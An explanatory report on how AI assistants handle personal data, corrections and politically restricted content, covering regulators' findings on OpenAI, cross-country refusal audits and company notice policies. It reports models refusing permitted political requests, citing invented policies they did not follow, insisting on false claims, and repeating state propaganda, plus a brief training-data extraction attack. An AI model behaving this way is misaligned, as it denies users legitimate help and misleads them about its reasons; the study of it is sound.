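Whether OpenAI can delete a person's data depends partly on where the data are. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed another case, in which someone had asked for all the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. According to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI said it could search its training data for an email address and had not found this person's. It said it had no index of people, like a search engine's, that would let it find every passage about someone. It promised to filter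 the person's verified data out of future training.

The regulator treated the dispute as settled because the complainant did not reply to its final letter. It did not rule on whether OpenAI's explanation was good enough.

A trained model is harder to search than its training data. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that its models do not store copies of the text they learn from. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. This spreads the influence of any one document through the model, so the company cannot isolate it.

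That description of training is fair, but it does not prove that the weights contain no personal data. In November 2023, Google researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat text "forever". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone obtaining such data from it is insignificant.

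The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published the most detailed findings in May 2026. Their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. The regulators had recommended that OpenAI make its models unlearn personal information collected without consent, or show why it could not.

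The regulators then disagreed about whether OpenAI's newer measures were enough. The federal commissioner accepted them, provided the company kept its promises. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their laws require consent. OpenAI had trained its models on people's data without it and had no way to obtain it, and blocking names in the answers does not solve that problem.

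### Four remedies for one false statement

Suppose an assistant tells people that the bookkeeper in Madrid went to prison for fraud, although the court acquitted her. The company could respond in four ways.

| Remedy | What disappears | What stays | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block her name in answers | Every answer that contains it | The model's tendency to make the claim | Everyone with the same name |
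| Block a web page | That page as a source | Other pages, and whatever the model learned in training | People who need the page for another reason |
| Correct the answer through instructions | The false claim, if the model follows them | The model's weights | People whom the model confuses with her |
| Train the model to forget | Ideally, the link between her and the claim | Perhaps traces, and older copies of the model | People asking about related subjects |

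When someone asks OpenAI to correct information, it first checks that the information relates to that person and that the model produces it. It then considers other factors, such as whether the person is a public figure. If the information is wrong, OpenAI may try to correct the model by training it further. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist, and filters check both users' questions and the model's answers against the list.

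This procedure works badly for people with common names. If OpenAI cannot establish that a statement concerns the person who complained, it will neither correct nor block the statement. A bookkeeper called María García might therefore get no help. If her name were unusual, OpenAI might block it completely, and clients could no longer ask about her services. OpenAI has since found a way to block single details without blocking the rest of an answer, but it described this to the Canadian regulators as a measure for public figures.

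Blocking a web page makes sense if the page contains the falsehood. The company could block it for every question, or only for questions about the bookkeeper, which would be closer to delisting. But the 2008 newspaper report said only that she was about to stand trial, which was true. If the assistant invented the conviction, blocking the report would remove one of the few reliable sources about her. A page about the acquittal would be more useful to the assistant than no page.

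Under OpenAI's newer method of correction, when someone asks for a correction, the company can nudge the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person, and to use what it finds. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5-Thinking's biographies of notable people had an error rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. The benefit is less certain for a private person who appears on only a few web pages, and a search could also find someone else with the same name.

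A more direct instruction could state that the court acquitted her. The model would then not need to find the right page, but the company would have to keep a note connecting her with fraud, and users can sometimes get assistants to reveal their hidden instructions. The instruction to search is safer because it does not have to mention the accusation.

The last remedy, machine unlearning, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is far too expensive to do for each request. A cheaper way is to train the existing model further until it no longer gives the information. Testers then have to work out whether the information is gone or the model has only learned not to give it in reply to the questions they tried.

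OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not currently reverse a model's training to delete information. It can replace the model, but this takes months or years. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Before training its current models, it used a new tool to mask names, telephone numbers and other personal details.

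Unlearning also works poorly against invented stories. Nobody had written that Holmen killed his sons, so OpenAI had no such text to remove. Removing every true statement about him would have left the model with even less information, and models often invent details about people because they have too little.

### When removal is still the better remedy

Under the CJEU's 2022 ruling, people who say a search result is false have to provide the proof. That is reasonable when a newspaper wrote the page, but not when an assistant invented the claim.

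It would be fairer for the person to report the statement and for the company to either find a reliable source for it or stop repeating it. Turley, for example, should not have to prove that he never harassed anyone when OpenAI could have looked for the cited article and found that it did not exist. For most invented claims, the best outcome is an accurate answer, because an empty one can make people suspicious and also hides harmless information.

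Correcting an answer does not help someone who objects to a true statement. Costeja did have debts, and the imaginary former mayor was convicted. If a court decided that the conviction should no longer be linked to the mayor's name, the closest equivalent to delisting would be for the assistant to omit it from answers about him but still discuss the trial when asked about bribery at the town hall. OpenAI's tool for blocking single details might be able to do the first part.

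Someone would still have to decide which true details to hide. OpenAI may refuse a request from a public figure, which it generally defines as someone with a significant online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. That test is crude compared with Google's, whose reviewers consider several factors. The Canadian regulators did not get enough evidence to say whether the process worked well.

### Who is liable for an invented claim

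In 2004, when an antisemitic site came first in Google's results for "Jew", the company refused to change the ranking. It called the result offensive but said its automated system was objective. An assistant's provider cannot attribute an answer to another author, and usually argues instead that it has warned users the assistant can make mistakes.

A court in the US state of Georgia accepted an argument of this kind in May 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money. The court considered OpenAI's warnings and the fact that the journalist had not believed the story. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

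The decision may not help OpenAI much when a reader is less careful. The Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT's confident tone encouraged people to trust it, and that its permanent warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the page. When they questioned a false statement about an academic, ChatGPT insisted that the statement was true.

Techdirt argues that responsibility should fall on whoever publishes a false answer without checking it. This works for a journalist or a blogger, whom the victim can identify and sue. But an employer who asks an assistant about the bookkeeper and rejects her application publishes nothing, and she may never learn why she didn't get the job.

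In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), Zittrain expects AI companies to reply that they could not afford to run their models if they were liable for everything the models produced. That defence is reasonable because no company can check every answer in advance, but it is weaker once a person has reported a specific falsehood. A law could make the company liable if its model kept repeating the claim after a fixed period, like the 28 days Hood gave OpenAI. Blocking the name would be the cheapest way to comply, so the law would also need to require a narrower correction wherever the company could make one.

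## 2025 and 2026: what audits of assistants have found

OpenAI's name filter was easy to notice because ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a sentence. Political restrictions are usually harder to notice. Researchers look for them by making the same request about several countries, or in several languages, and comparing the answers, much as Zittrain and Edelman compared national versions of Google in 2002.

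### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined whether laws against criticising rulers affect what models write for people in other countries. The researchers chose five places that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, they picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

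The audit used seven prompts. Two were requests for material critical of the target: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were requests for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were requests for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

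The researchers submitted every prompt five times to each of ten models from six companies, because answers vary between attempts. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers. All requests were in English and came from an Australian IP address in March 2026. The models ran on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off.

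An answer counted as a refusal if it did not do what the prompt asked, even if it was a flyer praising the king. Software labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Calvert (2026) puts the rate for China at 45% in *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary on the study. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive country as for a permissive one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

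### Which models refused

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

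The averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly two-thirds of the requests about restrictive countries and a little under half of those about permissive ones. Leaving out both DeepSeek models would hardly change the overall gap, so Chinese models do not account for it. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so a company-wide policy on foreign leaders probably does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

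Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia but wrote all five against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

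Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because people there can criticise their leaders freely, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Chinese censorship is a poor explanation, since Beijing would be unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president. Perhaps training had made the model more likely to refuse requests about Taiwan because it is a disputed subject, whichever side the user was on.

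### Whom to support and whom to protest against

The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about permissive countries and the same share for restrictive ones. When requests involved violence, they refused 94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones.

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. These results depend heavily on the few models that usually answered, and the estimates are imprecise.

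Llama 4 Maverick's answers are the most informative. Whenever it answered whether to support an authority in a restrictive country, the answer was no, usually on human rights grounds. But for all five of those countries, it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against authorities such as Xi and Erdoğan. A model that had absorbed these governments' propaganda would presumably have recommended supporting them. Llama's answers seem more consistent with concern for protesters' safety.

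Other models' answers suggest the same concern. Of 232 answers advising against protest in a restrictive country, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries.

By contrast, all 60 opinions that DeepSeek V3.2 gave about China's authorities were favourable, as were 84% of the 56 that DeepSeek R1 gave. Only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so it was not simply deferring to strict governments. Grok 4 Fast was almost as negative about Chile and the United States as about China, and may just have tended to answer that leaders don't deserve support.

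### Rules that the models cited and did not follow

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of the five flyers against Erdoğan. In one reply it wrote that it could not create protest materials about particular world leaders, and added: "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." That was false, since it wrote ten flyers against Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi on the grounds that it did not produce protest flyers or attacks on world leaders, but it wrote all five against Trump.

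Explanations that mention a law seem more believable, but if Gemini 3 Pro was following local speech laws, it did so inconsistently. It replied that it could not criticise Thailand's king or violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Its written reasoning mentioned such laws for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings. But it wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, even though Turkey was in the study because it also punishes people for criticising the authorities.

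A model explains a refusal in the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by generating plausible text. It has no record of which training examples made it refuse, and it may cite a policy that does not exist. The Board also warns against treating a model's step-by-step reasoning as a reliable account of what happened inside it. By contrast, when Google said that it had removed six results because of a copyright complaint, it knew the reason because it had received the complaint and removed the results.

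These explanations can do harm because they sound confident. A user who believed Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation would conclude that Anthropic forbids all flyers against politicians, and would have no reason to suspect that the refusal was related to Turkey. Researchers can still use the explanations as hints about what to test next.

### Limits of the study, and the response to it

The main result comes from two prompts, and different wording might have produced a different rate. The researchers also queried the models directly through an API. Ordinary users reach a model through an app, whose added instructions and filters may lead to more or fewer refusals. Tang (2026) blurred this distinction in the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* by attributing the refusals to "Anthropic's chatbot". Companies also update their models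 often, and the Board does not claim that its figures apply to later versions.

The study also did not test whether a user's location matters, since every request came from Australia. The flyer prompt did not mention Australia, and an IP address does not normally reach the model. The prompt began by placing the protest in the country concerned, for example "There is a protest in Thailand," so a model could reasonably have treated the user as someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for handing out the flyer.

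The Board nevertheless suggests that people planning a protest in Brisbane against events in China might get less help from these models. That is possible, but nobody tested it by asking the models for a flyer to use in Brisbane. The limerick prompt is a fairer test because it did not mention a protest, although writing a limerick about the Thai king could also be dangerous in Thailand.

The Board calls the effect "censorship-by-proxy". Its co-chair, Paolo Carozza, said that it "goes across borders", according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026). The term "censorship-by-proxy" suggests that the models are acting for the governments concerned, which the study cannot establish. The Board itself says that it could not determine the cause and that the effect may be unintentional. Someone in Australia who asks for a flyer against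 Xi and is refused is worse off whatever the cause.

When Fortune asked for comment, Meta declined and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Meta funds the Board but had no part in the research, and the results for its own Llama model were unflattering.

### The same petition in China and Canada

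Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy, and invented towns. The versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Asked in English, they refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the city was Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

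The American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused far less, but they too refused more of the requests set in China, 23% compared with practically none of the others. This supports the Board's finding with newer models and a different set of requests.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests for help with research or writing that a person would do alone. The difference remained when the activity supported the government, with the models refusing 54% of requests to organise people and 24% of requests for solo work. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

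The models were less selective than those censors, since they refused 42% of the requests that only criticised a government. They could evidently tell the two kinds of request apart. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the critical ones as not organising anybody. (Doubao refused to classify some of the requests.)

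All the real foreign countries in this experiment were democracies, so it cannot show whether the American models were reacting to China in particular or to authoritarian states in general. The users also introduced themselves as ordinary citizens and asked for help in named Chinese cities, so a model might have refused because helping seemed likely to put the user in danger, as in the Board's study.

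### What refusal counts miss in Chinese models

Pan and Xu put each of their 145 political questions to nine models in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The versions of Llama 2 and GPT tested refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Most of these models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025.

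DeepSeek refused some questions, and about 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate. Such answers from Chinese models sometimes disputed the question or left out its main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model answered, without mentioning the Great Firewall, that the government managed the internet according to law.

Noels and colleagues studied 156,486 answers from 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 and Russia's GigaChat Max. Each model answered in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals. Models tended to rely on either refusal or omission, rarely both, and censorship was generally heaviest for political figures from the model's own country.

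Comparisons between languages can also mislead when they count only refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, which might suggest that language hardly matters.

A test of the answers' content found a much larger difference. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of four Chinese models in April 2026. The researcher asked each model 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from food to political opposition, in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer for how far material about China had replaced material about the country or territory.

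Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese material substantially displaced the answer in these proportions of cases:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

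An English-only audit would have found little wrong with GLM-5. The subject of a question affected the answer more than the country it concerned, and questions about friendly and hostile governments were treated much the same. Questions about food, geography and history generally got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen 3.5 first said that Taiwan was part of China.

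The exact percentages are uncertain because each model answered each question only once per language and another model scored the answers. But scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as GLM-5's. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, so anyone counting only refusals would have classed them as helpful. In English, the figure was 2%.

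### Alice's answers about Bucha

Yandex, whose search engine follows Russia's register of banned sites, also makes an assistant called Alice. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes research published in January 2026 in which Ihor Samokhodskyi tested Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok on seven well-documented facts about Russia's war against Ukraine. He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers.

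Lithuania's Res Publica reports that in Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in six of seven answers, including that the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. In Ukrainian it mostly refused to answer or repeated such claims, and in English it refused.

In one of the English refusals, Alice began by answering correctly that there was no convincing evidence that the Bucha massacre was staged. A stock reply then replaced this text: "There are topics on which I may be mistaken. It's better to stay silent." Res Publica calls this deliberate concealment. The replacement shows that the model could produce the correct answer and that something checked the text afterwards, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a serving-layer restriction. It is unclear from this exchange whether Yandex had a rule about Bucha or a filter that blocked anything about the war.

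Alice's false answers in Russian are harder to explain, because they could come from Russian training data, later training or instructions. Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the audit was not meant to prove intent or establish causes.

DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed propaganda in two of its seven answers (29%) and gave misleading facts in one (14%), according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The Western assistants were generally reliable, although they sometimes presented the Russian account as one side of an open debate.

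### The same weights on different servers

The copies of DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 in the Board's tests ran on Google's cloud rather than DeepSeek's servers, with the optional filters off, so the results help to separate the models' behaviour from the effects of filters around them. V3.2 still gave only favourable opinions about China's authorities, which is strong evidence that the tendency is in its weights. This agrees with what Naseh and colleagues found when they ran R1 privately.

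The results from Bratislava are harder to interpret because they came through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies running the model. Those companies may add instructions or run altered versions, and CEIAS warns that the same question can get a different answer if it is sent by another route. Some of the Chinese slogans may therefore have come from instructions a company added. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by Qwen's platform as refusals, so their figures combine the model's restrictions with the platform's.

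A better test would be to send identical questions on the same day to DeepSeek's own service and to a private copy of the same version. Any restriction that appeared only on DeepSeek's service would come from something outside the model, and other companies could avoid it by running the weights themselves, but they would still get the restrictions that appeared in both. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. If that refusal is in the weights, it could also appear in a foreign travel company's assistant built on the model.

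### Three explanations, and how to test them

Leakage through Bing could come from a wrong setting or from shared search data. With an assistant, there are at least three possible causes: the company may have set a deliberate rule, its safety training may have made the model too cautious, or the model may have learned from censored text.

Given China's regulations, deliberate rules are a likely cause of the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused much less than the others. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain the difference. For the American models, these audits found no evidence of a rule protecting particular foreign leaders.

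Cautious training fits the American results better. It would explain why flyers were riskier than limericks, why Llama advised against both supporting and protesting, and perhaps why Claude was wary of Taiwan. Developers train models to avoid helping people come to harm, and that caution could extend to a user who seems to be planning a protest in Riyadh.

The best experimental evidence concerns training data. In a *Nature* study that Osmonbekov describes, Hannah Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

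The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in two languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. State media can apparently have this effect just by accounting for a large share of the text available in a language.

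This shows that censored data can change a model's opinions. It explains much less about the refusals in the Board's study. That study was in English, and in it Llama 4 Maverick criticised the Chinese Communist Party for its human rights record but refused to write a flyer against the party's leader.

Some fairly simple tests could help to separate the three causes:

| Test | Rule protecting a particular leader | Cautious safety training | Censored training data |
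|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the user and the protest are in Brisbane | Refusals continue | Refusals become rarer | Little change |
| Invent a country that jails people for insulting its king | The model writes the flyer | The model often refuses | The model writes the flyer |
| Ask for the same facts in another language | Similar answers | Similar answers | Different answers |
| Train two copies of a model, one without the censored text | No difference | No difference | The copies differ |

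Anyone with access to an assistant could run the first two tests in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues came close to running the second with their invented towns, but those towns had no harsh speech laws that could trigger a model's caution. The language test is weaker, because a rule or safety training can also work better in one language than in another. Pan and Xu tried it and found that all their models refused more in Chinese. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so censored text could explain only part of that gap.

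Repeated testing could also help. If a government demanded a new rule, the assistant's answers might change suddenly soon afterwards, and a monthly record like the one in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* would show when. The record would need to cover a fixed version of the model as well as the latest one, because an ordinary update can also change refusal rates. In that study, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

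None of these tests could show whether a model had been given a rule to be careful wherever the law punishes critics, because it would behave just like a model that had become too cautious by accident. Only the company's instructions and training records could show that the caution was deliberate.

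## 2025 and 2026: notices and country-specific limits for generated answers

An outside audit can show that an assistant treats two countries differently, but it can rarely show why. The company that makes the assistant does know which restrictions it imposed on purpose. OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users about some of these, but its documents differ on how much it has promised.

### What OpenAI has promised

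OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 opens with "red-line principles", which are commitments about the company's own conduct. Under one of them, localization, the adaptation of a model to a particular country, must not override the more binding rules in the document, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Read literally, this means that a government that wants ChatGPT to leave out a fact only has to make it illegal to publish. OpenAI could still refuse on other grounds, because another red line prohibits using its models to erode "participation in civic processes" and has no exception for local law. OpenAI would have to decide whether a law against criticising election officials violated that principle.

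OpenAI makes a much more specific promise about notices in its February localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). If the law requires OpenAI to omit something from a ChatGPT answer, the answer will include the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds, which matters because governments sometimes want official statements inserted as well as facts removed.

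OpenAI's policy repeats the Model Spec's limit on localization but omits its exception for legal compliance. OpenAI now promises that localization may affect an answer's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". It can't keep that promise if it also removes facts whenever a law requires it, unless obeying the law doesn't count as localization. The Model Spec's exception made this clear, and omitting it makes the policy sound stricter than it is.

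The promised notice could also be vague. A line reading "political content, removed under local law" would give a type and a reason, but users would learn little more from it than they did from google.cn's notice. How much they learn will depend largely on how broad a "type of information" OpenAI chooses.

In March 2026 OpenAI described a related commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains that the Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter outside the model could therefore cut a sentence from an answer without the model breaking any rule. The February promise is wider because it applies to whatever the user finally reads.

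Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts of the Model Spec and reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision left the red-line principles unchanged. If so, they still contain the exception for legal compliance and still do not require a notice in each answer. The February promise presumably still holds, but OpenAI could abandon it without changing those principles. Even a rule in the Model Spec would not prove that ChatGPT follows it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's caution that its working models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

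### A version for the United Arab Emirates

The commitments on localization and notices apply to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products for the general public. OpenAI only encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their members, to follow the same principles. What people in the United Arab Emirates learn about restrictions there could therefore depend on which kind of product they use.

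On 6 February 2026, the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was preparing a model for the Emirati government with G42, an AI group chaired by the president's brother. The model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. Someone who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the model would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI was training an existing model further because building one from scratch would cost too much.

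The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applied. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might see a message that the request broke local law.

OpenAI could thus keep its promise to people who use ChatGPT at home while an official using the government's version saw no notice. The official could ask the public ChatGPT the same question, much as Chinese users compared google.cn with google.com. But both versions might omit whatever Emirati law prohibits, so someone abroad would also have to ask the question for a full comparison.

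In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with OpenAI. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that they followed a meeting between the emirate's crown prince and Sam Altman. Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi also wants to add AI agents to its government workforce. A restriction on political subjects would matter far more in a school than in software that processes permits, because pupils may not know enough to notice that an account of their country's history is incomplete.

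It is unclear whether any ChatGPT user in the Emirates has seen one of the promised notices. OpenAI could settle this by publishing an example.

### Other companies' policies and the Oversight Board's recommendations

Google and Microsoft made a similar promise long before OpenAI. As members of the Global Network Initiative, they agreed to tell users when a government restriction led them to remove something and to name the authority responsible. If they apply this to their assistants, users should learn more from them than from OpenAI, which has not promised to name the authority. But companies wrote the Initiative's rules in 2008 for items that could be removed, such as search results.

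Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules. This may produce better judgment in unforeseen cases, but it is harder to audit. Anyone can check whether an answer carries a promised notice, but it is much harder to check whether a model has been as candid as a person of good character would be.

OpenAI has a separate policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. According to Asare-Kyei's summary, it describes how the company evaluates such requests, including their effect on human rights, and says that OpenAI "may" inform users unless the law forbids it. The February policy says that OpenAI will inform them. A company that intends to give notice every time should write "will" in both policies.

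The Oversight Board recommended broader notices in July 2026. It wants companies to tell users clearly when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. Of these causes, companies would probably be most reluctant to disclose informal pressure. A company that gives in to such pressure, for example a telephone call, can change its rules first and then truthfully cite company policy.

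The Board also asked companies to publish their policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage from training onwards. It wants them to look for restrictions that a model has learned by accident and try to correct them, and to describe their safety measures to the businesses and governments that build on their models. They would do this in standard documents such as model cards, which summarise how a model behaves and how its developer tested it. These documents could help the foreign travel company whose assistant won't discuss part of the Great Wall, if the developer knew about the problem and was willing to disclose it.

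These recommendations fit the Board's findings, since it could not tell from its audit which restrictions were deliberate and which were accidental. But a company can only give notice of restrictions it knows about, so for accidental ones, the request to look for them matters more than the notice.

### Counting the demands

Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page includes no count of government demands to change what ChatGPT tells people.

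European law requires OpenAI to report some demands of that kind, and the company has reported none. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers mid-February to December 2024, reports no orders from EU member states. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports none for the following year. The count covers only legally binding orders to act against illegal content or provide information under two articles of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

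A government can put heavy pressure on a company without issuing such an order. Italy's fine of November 2024 fell within the first reporting period, but the reported count was still zero, presumably because the fine came under privacy law. A minister's complaint about an answer would not count either.

The zeros may still mean that European governments have rarely ordered OpenAI to suppress particular answers. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so an authority seldom has a public post to name in its order, unlike the Turkish court in the Grok case.

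The Oversight Board put the same question to governments, sending freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in five countries, but it received none of the information it wanted. Asare-Kyei reports that the Board chose the countries based on how many demands their governments sent to social media companies, so these agencies were promising places to look.

Britain's technology department first said that answering would cost too much, then did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. India's Election Commission refused again on appeal. Citizens who wanted to know about such demands would therefore have to rely on the companies, whose reports don't cover them.

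### What European law will require of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now legally a very large online search engine. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights and elections. It must also submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish further reports.

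These duties clearly apply to ChatGPT when it searches the web, but it is less clear whether they apply when it answers from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, which suggests that the Commission may treat functions of one product separately. But a company must also assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify. That reading seems more sensible, because the same model can write both kinds of answer and a restriction in its weights would affect both.

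Researchers may gain more from the designation than users do. Once regulators have vetted them, they can request internal data to study risks to the public in the EU. They might ask how often a filter removed political material, or which web pages ChatGPT's search function never uses. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. However, OpenAI can only hand over records it has, and training a model does not produce a record of the facts it learns to avoid.

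None of the duties that Vermeulen and Lemoine list would make OpenAI tell users when a particular answer is incomplete. The required reports may not reveal the omissions either, since OpenAI could leave blocked sources out of them, just as Microsoft left ordinary delisting out of its report on Bing.

### How a company can know that something is missing

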